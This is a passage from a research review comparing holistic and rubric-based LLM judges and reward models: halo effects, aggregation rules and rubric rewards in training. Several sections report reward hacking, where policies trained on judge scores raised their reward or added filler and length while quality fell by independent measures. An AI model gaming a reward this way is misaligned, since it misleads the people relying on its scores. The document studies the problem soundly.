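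Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges (the twelfth was no longer available) mark the English essays that the people had marked, on the same traits. This took 7,700 more calls. Sunkavalli then used a single model for each set to analyse the judges' and people's marks together.

| English essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
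| Set 8 | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

In this check, no judge showed more halo than the trained human rater with the higher halo statistic on either set. But this doesn't show that the judges have less halo than people. The human marks hadn't changed, yet the human raters' statistics rose from .00–.26 to .36–.59 when the judges were added to the model. A likely reason is that the judges' marks then dominated the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who thought an essay was better than the judges did would be above the expected mark on every trait, and the statistic would count that honest disagreement as halo.

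Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved until someone preregisters a comparison on the same essays. Sunkavalli also acknowledges in the audit that the check came after the planned result was known, and that a result in the other direction might not have prompted a check.

### One criterion at a time

A judge that gives five marks in one reply has its earlier marks in context when it generates the later ones. Separate calls prevent this. In an exploratory test outside the original plan, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 Portuguese essays, using a separate call for each competency of each essay. The median halo statistic fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved.

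The judge still reads the whole essay in every call, so it can form the same impression five times. Eckes and Jin describe a similar limit on using a different person to rate each trait. That design seems to reduce illusory halo, but the raters may all react to the same features of a text. Separate calls can also lower the statistic without changing the judge's impression. Random variation in a single reply can push all five marks up together, but in separate calls it affects each mark independently.

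In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, scoring criteria separately did little to improve accuracy. Three language-model judges marked the same answers with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric at once. They gave a verdict for each criterion in both modes, so neither was implicit aggregation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from single criteria to the whole rubric.

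| Material | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, chemistry answers | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench, chatbot replies on health | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| ELLIPSE, language learners' essays | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| LFQA, long answers to questions | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |

On RiceChem and HealthBench, the 90 per cent interval for every change lay within five points of zero. Across all nine sets of material, 16 of the 27 comparisons had intervals within that range and showed no clear difference, seven were inconclusive and four showed a clear difference. Only the two gains on ELLIPSE remained significant after the study's main correction for multiple comparisons, and both favoured using the whole rubric. Scoring one criterion at a time cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

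HealthBench is a weak test of halo because its answers had only two criteria on average. RiceChem had almost seven, but its criteria are about whether specific content is present, which probably leaves less room for a general impression than a mark for style does. Essays are closer to the material in Sunkavalli's audit, and two of the three judges did better on them with the whole rubric. One reason may be that they marked less harshly. Luna's marks on ELLIPSE were on average 1.28 levels too low with single criteria and 1.05 too low with the whole rubric. A judge that becomes less harsh can choose the correct level more often, whether or not its halo changes.

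### Less halo without more accuracy

Halo and accuracy can change independently, because halo concerns how errors on different features are related, while accuracy on a feature depends on how large its errors are.

Suppose the error in each of five feature scores has variance 1, of which 0.31 comes from a general impression that affects all five equally and 0.69 is specific to the feature. The errors then correlate at .31. If scoring each feature in a separate call reduces the shared part to 0.16 but increases the specific part to 0.84, the correlation falls to .16. The error variance of each score is still 1, so accuracy on single criteria stays the same.

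Separate calls would make the total more reliable. Shared errors add up, while independent ones partly cancel, so the error variance of the average of the five scores falls from 0.45 to 0.33. But comparisons between features get worse. An impression that raises accuracy and clarity equally doesn't change the difference between them, but independent errors do, and the error variance of that difference rises from 1.38 to 1.68. Sunkavalli recommends separate calls for anyone who wants to see a writer's strengths and weaknesses, but in this case they would make that profile less reliable.

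If separate calls instead removed part of the shared error and added no new error, the specific part would stay at 0.69 and the shared part would have to fall to 0.13 to give the same correlation of .16. Each score's error would then fall by 18 per cent, and accuracy should improve. The RiceChem and HealthBench results show little sign of this, though they come from different judges and material than the halo measurements.

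The rubric study found that seeing the whole rubric affects individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict on 24 per cent of criteria when it saw the whole rubric. When the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the answers, about 14 per cent of verdicts changed, so random variation explains only part of the difference. Except on the essays, the additional changes corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

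Human labels can also hide an improvement in a judge. In HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies that the same study used, people's correctness ratings correlate at .94 with their ratings of overall helpfulness, so only about 12 per cent of the variance in correctness is separate from helpfulness. If the raters' general impression produced some of that overlap, a judge with the same impression will match the labels better than one that assesses correctness alone.

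A general impression doesn't always mislead. When good qualities really occur together, a judge that can't tell whether a technical claim is right may do well to infer it from how careful the rest of the answer is. Haberman makes the same point about exam totals in his work on subscores. In such cases, removing the general impression removes useful information along with the bias.

### Deleting the evidence

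A more direct way to test a feature score is to remove what it is supposed to measure. Fan and Yoon (2026) ran such a test on medical answers in *MetaRubric*. They call it vacuous credit when a judge marks a criterion as satisfied although the answer lacks the required information or action. In their example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot only notes that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge awards the credit.

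Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that could satisfy a chosen criterion and kept the generic statements. The other, a control, deleted only statements that did nothing to satisfy that criterion. The same judges then scored the original and edited versions. The table shows how often the credit remained.

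| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge would score 0 per cent in the first column and 100 in the second. The two figures differ by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini, so losing the required content mattered only slightly more than losing irrelevant sentences. They differ by 25 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Both are small models, and the test doesn't show how much better a stronger judge would do.

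Halo is one explanation. The rest of the answer may read like the work of a competent doctor, so the judge may assume that the missing part is there. A judge would also still give credit if it read the criterion loosely, for instance by accepting a mention of regional guidelines as considering the patient's location. Fan and Yoon treat vague criteria as part of the problem. Some credit may also remain because GPT-5.5 failed to delete everything relevant. A more direct test for halo could delete the required content and also make the rest of the answer less polished. If the judge then withdrew credit it had given after the first deletion, the general impression would be a likely cause.

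The errors matter when these scores train a model. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on health questions with each judge in turn. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

Under their remedy, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is evidence to support it. Only the lowest counts. A missing fact should lower the result even if the judge still marks the criterion as satisfied. But the same judge gives all three scores, so an impression strong enough to affect one may affect the others.

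Fan and Yoon added a check that avoids this problem. A separate small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the required facts using only the chatbot's response. They keep only questions that the model can't answer without that response, so fluency doesn't help a response that omits the facts. The full method also revises the rubric and its weights during training. It raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with training on a fixed judge, but that gain doesn't measure the effect of the stricter scoring alone.

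## Holistic and decomposed scoring compared on the same answers

Most developers use either a holistic score or a set of feature scores, so researchers have usually tested one against the other. They apply both to the same answers and measure which one picks better answers or agrees more closely with people. The score that does worse might still add information to the other. If the two methods differed in nothing else, the result would show which qualities each responds to, but they have usually differed in several other ways.

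### Compositional preference models

Go and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023, using their fitted sum of feature scores, which they call a compositional preference model. A language model marks each of the 13 features from 1 to 10 in a separate call, and the answer's length serves as a 14th feature. The logistic regression then predicts people's choices from the differences between the two answers' rescaled scores:

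$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(x,y_1) - r_c(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

where $r_c$ is the rescaled score on feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ its fitted weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward model's score. The regression has only 14 weights to learn.

For the main comparison, the researchers used the same three-billion-parameter language model, Flan-T5-XL, to score the 13 features and, separately, trained it as a standard reward model that returns one holistic score. A smaller model then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each method selected the answer it scored highest. Another language model, Claude 2, judged whether that answer was better than one drawn at random from the same 16. A method that chose at random would win about half the time.

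The table shows win rates on two collections of human choices. HH-RLHF contains replies from an AI assistant, and SHP contains replies that people wrote to Reddit posts.

| Method | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard reward model on Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Other standard reward models, trained on more data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

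On HH-RLHF, the gap between 0.742 and 0.588 is more than three times its standard error. On SHP, the gap is 0.016, which could easily be chance. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial. In the last row, a holistic reward model with more training data did at least as well as the features, which suggests that the low 0.588 doesn't reflect a limit of holistic scoring.

The outcome in this experiment was itself a holistic score from a language model. Claude 2 was instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, all of which are close to features on the list. A method that scores those features may agree with such a judge's scores more than it would with people's.

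### Prompting and decomposition

Go and colleagues take the higher win rate as a sign that it helps to decompose preferences and have a language model score the parts. But the number of scores isn't the only difference between the two Flan-T5-XL methods. One trains the model on human choices to produce a single score, while the other prompts it with questions to produce 14. An experiment in the paper's appendix partly separates these differences. They started with the helpfulness feature alone, a score for whether the answer "is helpful for the original poster", and then added the others roughly in order of their fitted weights.

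| Features used | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.707 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.754 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.037 |
| All 14 | 0.742 | 0.034 |

Helpfulness, which is close to a holistic score, reached 0.707 alone. The human choices had almost no effect on its ranking of the answers, because with only one feature, any positive weight gives the same order. Yet this single prompted question did much better than the standard reward model trained on those choices. Go and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small for the standard model, while the prompted model could draw on what Flan-T5-XL had already learned.

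Prompting therefore accounts for 0.119 of the total difference of 0.154 between the two methods, and the other 13 features account for 0.035. If the trials were independent, the standard error of that 0.035 is about 0.045, so the experiment gives little evidence that the features helped. Rewording the feature descriptions changed the win rate by 0.025, almost as much as the difference attributed to the features.

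Even if the gain of 0.035 is real, it might not come from measuring additional qualities. Flan-T5-XL gives whole-number marks from 1 to 10, so several of the 16 answers may share the top mark for helpfulness. Additional marks break these ties, but a second, reworded helpfulness question could also do that.

Helpfulness was always on the list, so this experiment tests only what the other features add to a holistic score. Testing what the holistic score adds to those features would require fitting them first and then adding helpfulness, much as Hashemi and colleagues removed the overall question from their rubric.

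### Why the helpfulness weight is hard to read

The fitted weights don't answer that reverse question because they conflict. Helpfulness has the largest weight, 0.246, when GPT-3.5 scores the features, but only the ninth largest of 14, 0.037, when Flan-T5-XL scores them. Yet the Flan-T5-XL helpfulness score is the one that reached 0.707 alone.

Overlap can explain this, since it makes fitted weights unstable, and Go and colleagues found that most of the features correlate positively.

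Suppose helpfulness and detail correlate at .9. A total that weights each at 0.25 then correlates at .98 with one that weights helpfulness at 0.05 and detail at 0.45. The two totals would rank nearly all answers in the same order, but helpfulness seems to matter as much as detail in the first and hardly at all in the second.

The regression also penalised large weights, which affects how weight is divided among overlapping features. One common penalty tends to keep one of these features and set the weights of the rest to zero, while another tends to spread the weight among them. The researchers chose the type and strength of penalty by cross-validation, so the two sets of weights may have been fitted with different penalties. Flan-T5-XL may also be worse at judging helpfulness than GPT-3.5 when it has other features to rely on. The weights alone can't distinguish these explanations.

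The weight on readability is similarly unstable, at 0.184 under GPT-3.5 and −0.120 under Flan-T5-XL, so its sign is not reliable evidence of whether people like readable answers.

### Features found automatically

Go and colleagues wrote their features by hand, so a poor result for the features could just mean that they left something out. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, replaced the handwritten list with one generated by a program. A language model compares each text with five others and proposes features that set it apart. The program groups near-duplicates and discards rare features. It then builds the list by repeatedly adding the feature that most helps a second language model predict the wording of the texts, without using people's preferences between answers.

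The researchers had GPT-4 score answers on these features and on Go and colleagues' original 14, then fitted a model to predict human choices from each set of scores. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out choices that the model predicted correctly. The win rate is again how often the model's highest-scoring answer among several generated ones beats a random one, this time with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

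| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

On SHP, going from 14 to 50 automatic features raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while the win rate fell by 13.5 points. Accuracy was measured on pairs of replies that people wrote, and the win rate on answers from a small language model. Picking the top answer out of many also favors any answer that a fitted weight happens to overrate, and a model with 50 weights has more chances for such errors.

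Even with the same scoring model, a longer list of features can therefore look better or worse than a shorter one depending on the outcome. On these two measures, Bravansky and colleagues compared only lists of features, so their results don't show how a single holistic question to GPT-4 would have done.

### Training a reward model on named principles

Decomposed scoring can be trained instead of prompted. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to judge answers on one named principle at a time. They used people's written comments on what was good or bad about chatbot answers. A language model extracted principles from each comment, such as clarity or accuracy of information, and recorded whether the answer satisfied them. The researchers removed every principle about helpfulness, because helpfulness describes overall quality, and kept the others only if every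 annotator's comments contained a close match.

A 70-billion-parameter model then learned to answer yes or no when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. Its score is

$$r(x,y,p) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x,y,p) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x,y,p)$$

where $p$ is the principle. To use the model on a benchmark, the researchers chose one principle for each category of questions, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. The score therefore depends on a single feature, and no formula combines several.

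They compared this model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. They also tested two intermediate versions. One was trained only to predict whether an answer was helpful, so it was a holistic scorer trained on yes-or-no labels. The other was the full model restricted to "accuracy of information" for every question. The figures are percentages of pairs in which the model gave the better answer the higher score.

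| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no on helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles in training, one in testing | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many principles in training, chosen by category in testing | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The full model beat the Bradley-Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench lead shrinks by 5.4 points when the full model uses the same principle for every category. Much of that lead therefore came from a person telling the model what kind of question it was judging. The Bradley-Terry model didn't get this additional input and had to infer the kind of question from the prompt.

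The choice of principles may also have inflated the reported scores. The researchers used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning problems, though those problems aren't obviously about ethics. They say only that each principle was the best fit for its category, which doesn't rule out that they tried several on the benchmark and kept the one that scored highest.

The models' training data also only partly matched. The Bradley-Terry model learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers, while the principle model learned from comments of 50 to 250 words on each answer. A comment that names a missing step gives a model more information than a bare preference, so some of the gain may come from richer labels.

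The clearest difference between the models concerns style. In RM-Bench's easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the worse answer does. The Bradley-Terry model scored 89.2 per cent on easy pairs, against 85.5 for the other model, but only 64.2 on hard pairs, against 80.5. This suggests that style partly affected its holistic score, and that naming a principle removed much of that effect in the other model. On a separate test built from human labels on seven principles, including clarity and relevance, the models were closer, at 91.6 and 89.5 per cent, a difference of about ten of 487 pairs.

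*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller differences in a stricter comparison, which kept the base model and training data fixed and varied how the reward was built from them. A single score predicted 70.7 per cent of the human choices in SHP. A weighted average of five learned scores, with weights that could depend on the prompt, predicted 72.9 per cent. But the weights were nearly the same for every prompt. Each of the five scores is a linear function of the base model's internal state, and a fixed average of linear functions is also linear. So the gain of 2.2 points probably came more from the training procedure than from splitting the reward into parts. When the researchers changed the training objective so that the five scores specialised in recognisable subjects such as cooking or fiction, accuracy fell to 70.2 per cent.

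### Checking claims or judging the whole answer

A researcher using prompted judges can change the instructions while keeping the model and the answers fixed. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, did this for a task in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate as fully, partly or not at all supported by the reference. A candidate that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partly supported.

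One set of instructions told the judge to break the candidate into separate claims and check each against the reference. Another gave it a holistic rubric on correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to stylistic bias, and told it not to list claims. A third told it to list the claims in the reference and look for each one in the candidate. A fourth asked for both lists. In every design, the judge decided the final verdict itself, and no formula combined the claims.

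The comparison used three sets of questions, with 200 questions and 400 candidate answers from each. Many ASQA questions are ambiguous and so have several correct answers, and QAMPARI's answers are lists. In both sets, half the candidates were exact copies of the reference and the other half contained only the first half of the accepted answers. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on ASQA.

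| Judge | Candidate's claims | Holistic | Reference's claims | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not run | not run |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |

The holistic judge was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than the judge that checked the candidate's claims on ASQA, and 1.75 to 7.0 points more accurate on QAMPARI. It also used fewer tokens. A judge that called everything fully supported would score 50 per cent on ASQA, and the two weakest results in the table are barely better than that. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 per cent of the incomplete candidates when it checked claims.

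The ibuprofen answer shows why. Each claim in it is true, so a list of its claims doesn't reveal the missing advice. To notice the omission, a judge has to start from what the answer should contain. Checking the answer for each of the reference's claims does that, and it beat the holistic judge on ASQA by 12.5 to 21.25 points, though it used 28 to 29 per cent more tokens. On the same answers, decomposition produced the best results when the judge broke down the reference and the worst when it broke down the answer.

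On TruthfulQA the order of the first two designs reversed, and the one that checks the candidate's claims was ahead of the holistic one by 0.5 to 3.25 points, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges. TruthfulQA's wrong candidates are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, and checking claims is a good way to find a contradiction.

Prompt detail could have biased the result, because the holistic rubric covered completeness and the basic claim-checking instructions did not. Zhang tested claim-checking instructions that included "factual accuracy and completeness" on 50 of the ASQA candidates. Opus 4.6 stayed at 78 per cent, while three wordings of the holistic rubric gave 88 to 94 per cent. Limits on the length of the judge's reply didn't change which method scored higher either.

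Zhang asked for the verdict first and the lists of claims after it. A judge that follows this order can't use the lists to reach its verdict unless it has already reasoned through them. The large differences show that the instructions alone changed the verdicts, but a judge that wrote the claims first might do better still.

Zhang also counted the questions on which one design did better than the other, which comes closer to measuring added information than average accuracy does. Of the 200 ASQA questions, the holistic judge did better than the check of the reference's claims on none with Opus 4.6, one with GPT-4.1 and two with Gemini Flash Lite, so it could correct almost none of that check's mistakes on these labels. It did better than the check of the candidate's claims on 30 to 67 questions and worse on one to eight, so it is a much more promising addition to that check.

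These figures depend on a strict definition of completeness. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates and accepted nine ASQA answers that the original labels treated as incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but omitted its passage through Congress. Under Zhang's labels, checking the candidate's claims beat the holistic judge by one or two candidates, and checking the reference's claims came last. One person's labels on 60 candidates can't establish which design people would prefer, but they show that the ranking can reverse when only the labels change.

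### How the rule for combining scores affects agreement

Zhang's judges combined their findings internally. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B give either one overall mark or separate marks, and combined the separate marks with a fixed rule. The models marked three sets of school essays and a set of chatbot answers to detailed instructions. The researchers measured agreement between human and model marks with Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order each pair of texts. It is 1 if the two sets agree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated.

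Analytic rubrics, which ask for separate marks, didn't consistently bring GPT-4o's marks closer to people's. On the first essay set, GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on four of five separate traits than on the overall mark. On the other two sets, it mostly agreed better on the overall mark. The researchers think this may be because the overall rubric for the first set was unusually complex, so splitting it up made the task easier.

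This comparison uses a different target for each method, checking trait marks against people's trait marks and overall marks against people's overall marks. It may simply be easier to agree on an essay's ideas than on its overall quality. Huynh and colleagues also compare the judges' combined trait marks with people's overall marks, which gives both methods the same target. The table shows each method's best result across the rubric versions they tried.

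| Material | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, combined | Llama, overall | Llama, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 1 | .437 | .401 | .576 | .470 |
| Essay set 4 | .695 | .682 | .700 | .710 |
| Essay set 6 | .644 | .644 | .680 | .671 |
| Following instructions | .585 | .474 | .578 | .424 |

The overall mark agreed better in six of the eight cases, tied in one and did worse in one. But the rule for combining the essay marks probably explains part of this. The researchers used Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. An essay with marks of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 doesn't beat one with marks of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, though almost any average would put it far ahead. If five trait scores were unrelated and never tied, one essay would dominate the other in only one pair out of 16.

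The rule is especially strict for the language models. People gave whole-number marks, so two essays often tie on a trait, and a tie doesn't prevent dominance. The researchers calculated each model's mark as the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. These averages almost never tie, and a difference between 3.97 and 3.99 on one trait is enough to block a verdict that the other four traits support.

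Huynh and colleagues chose Pareto dominance because it requires no assumption about how much each trait matters, and they treat the resulting agreement as a lower bound. This caution was reasonable because the trait and overall rubrics covered different things. The overall rubric for the first essay set told markers to ignore spelling and grammar, while the trait rubric included a mark for conventions. A well-argued essay with poor spelling could therefore earn a high overall mark without dominating any other essay. Even human trait marks, combined by the same rule, agreed with human overall marks at only .59 to .68.

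The instruction-following data avoid this mismatch because the same three experts gave both kinds of mark on the same requirements. The researchers combined the verdicts into the percentage of requirements met, which treats a missing title as being as serious as a poem on the wrong subject. The overall mark again agreed better with people, but the set had only 250 answers, and GPT-4o's rise from .536 to .585 after receiving examples for the overall mark was not statistically significant.

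The format in which GPT-4o gave its separate verdicts mattered as much as the choice between holistic and decomposed scoring. Its agreement with the experts was .464 when it judged each requirement in its own call, but fell to .167 when it judged them all in one reply, because it said yes too often. A researcher who tested only the single-reply format would have attributed the low agreement to decomposition, although it was largely an effect of the format.

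### Designing a fair comparison

To measure the effect of decomposition alone, a researcher has to ensure that the model, the detail of the prompt, the data and the rule for combining scores don't favour either method. Using the same base model is not enough if one method trains it and the other only prompts it. The researcher should test holistic and decomposed versions of both the trained and the prompted model. Go and colleagues' experiment lacks a model trained to score features, and RLBFF lacks a prompted model of either kind.

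The holistic and feature prompts should name the same criteria, and both methods should use the same amount of computation. A method with 13 feature questions makes 13 calls per answer, so for a fair comparison, the holistic method could ask about overall quality in 13 different wordings and average the results. If the features still do better, neither the extra calls nor averaging out random error can fully explain the difference.

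A matched comparison gives both methods the same access to human labels. Fitting the feature weights uses human choices, but fitting a weight to a single prompted score only rescales it and leaves the ranking unchanged. The researcher could put some of the same choices into the holistic judge's prompt as examples, or compare the holistic score with an equal-weight sum of the feature scores, which uses no human choices. Comparing the equal-weight sum with a fitted one would also show how much the result depends on the combination rule, if the researcher fits the weights on separate prompts.

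A study that scores the same answers both ways has a holistic score, a full set of feature scores and an outcome for every answer. The researcher can then run the nested-model test on the same data by fitting just one more model. The test shows whether the less predictive score adds information that the other lacks.

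## What each kind of score misses when a model is trained on it

The nested-model test covers only the answers a researcher collected, and training changes the answers a model writes. A language model rewarded for a high score writes more of whatever raises it, including kinds of answer that were rare in the collection. Two scores that agreed on the collected answers can disagree on these new ones.

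Suppose users judge an answer by its accuracy plus its focus (how closely it keeps to the question). The rubric covers only accuracy, while a judge's overall score captures both. Before training, accuracy has a variance of 1 and focus a variance of 0.01, because almost every answer keeps to the question. If the two are uncorrelated, the accuracy score explains 99 per cent of the variance in users' judgments and the overall score adds 1 per cent. A developer might reasonably drop the overall score and train on accuracy alone. The model then learns to include every correct fact it can. Most answers are now accurate, but some wander far from the question, so both variances might end up at 0.25. The overall score would then add 50 per cent, even though the judge and the rubric haven't changed.

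Training on an informative score can also make it useless. If answers with a careful tone tend to be more accurate on details that a rubric omits, a judge that rewards the tone adds information to the rubric. But a model trained on that judge's score learns to use the tone in every answer, so the tone no longer predicts whether those details are correct.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that judges' results on fixed answers did not reliably predict their results in training. They taught small judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained chat models on the small judges' scores. On fixed answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly agreed with the stronger judge slightly better than a four-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first. But chat models trained on the larger judge's scores got low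 marks from the stronger judge, while one trained on the smaller judge's scores got high marks, though not because its answers were better. Most of the models trained on direct scores eventually got the maximum of 9 from their own judge, so its scores could no longer help predict differences between their answers.

### Rubrics as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit and implicit aggregation as training rewards on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, stating a safe dose for the first four hours is an essential criterion, and interpreting one of the blood results is optional.

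For explicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the score was the weighted average of these verdicts. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls were worded so that an answer earned credit for avoiding the mistake. In a rubric with two essential, two important and two optional criteria and one pitfall, the weights add up to 4.9. An answer that misses one essential criterion but meets all the others gets 3.9/4.9 = 0.80, while one that misses only the two important criteria gets 3.5/4.9 = 0.71.

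For implicit aggregation, the same judge saw each criterion's label, such as "essential", and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turned each answer's reward $r_i$ into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group of 16. It then made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Only differences between answers to the same question matter, and a group in which every answer earns the same reward teaches the model nothing.

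Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on an overall mark from a judge without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Explicit aggregation also beat the untrained model, but Gunjal and colleagues found that its fixed weights could be brittle. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also marked the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to write answers that it marks highly. The GPQA-Diamond questions have known correct answers, so the smaller gain there is harder to explain this way.

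In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Each reward in the table is a single overall score, and the rewards differ only in the material given to the judge.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
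| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Even a rubric that o3-mini wrote without the reference answer raised the score by about eight points. The score was still 31.9 per cent when the small model Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote the rubrics, so any advantage o3-mini had over the judge in medical knowledge doesn't explain the gain. An overall score can therefore miss requirements that a plain list would bring to the judge's attention. However, HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics, so it may favour models trained with them.

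### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

A weighted sum has a different weakness, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines in detail. If the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$. Raising $p_i$ therefore increases the expected reward in proportion to $w_i$, however hard criterion $i$ is to meet.

Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question has 20 criteria of equal weight. One is that the answer says whether the two drugs can be taken together, and others are for things like a reminder to read the leaflet. An answer that doesn't say whether the drugs can be combined loses 0.05, and adding the reminder makes up the loss. During training, the model will learn to add the reminder much sooner than it learns the pharmacology.

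One remedy is to put criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. If the criteria hold independently, the payment for raising $p_i$ in a group with weight $W$ (as a share of the total) becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = W \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Take a group of four that carries 0.20 of the weight, with three easy criteria that hold 90 per cent of the time and a critical one that holds 10 per cent of the time. Under the sum, each pays at a rate of 0.05. In the group, the critical criterion pays 0.20 × 0.9³ = 0.146, and each easy one pays 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.016.

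The drawback is that at first only 7 per cent of answers meet all four criteria and get the credit. In 55 per cent of groups of eight answers, none does, and those groups give the training algorithm no information about these criteria.

Before any training, the researchers tested these incentives by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the 0-to-100 reward changed.

| Edit | Separate criteria, summed | Criteria in groups | Whole checklist, one score |
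|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Only the sum rewarded a bare mention much. Under all three methods, omitting the key advice lowered the reward by little more than a harmless paraphrase changed it, so grouping and overall scoring were hardly better than the sum at detecting the omission. Their improvement came mainly from no longer rewarding filler. The needless test is more revealing about holistic scores. It lowered the overall score by 4.5 points even though no criterion forbade it, so the judge was responding to something beyond the listed criteria.

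### Changing only the aggregation

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions three times with each kind of reward, keeping the questions, the wording of the criteria and the training algorithm the same. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, and resembles what the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the training didn't use, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly.

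| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Separate criteria, summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole checklist, one score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

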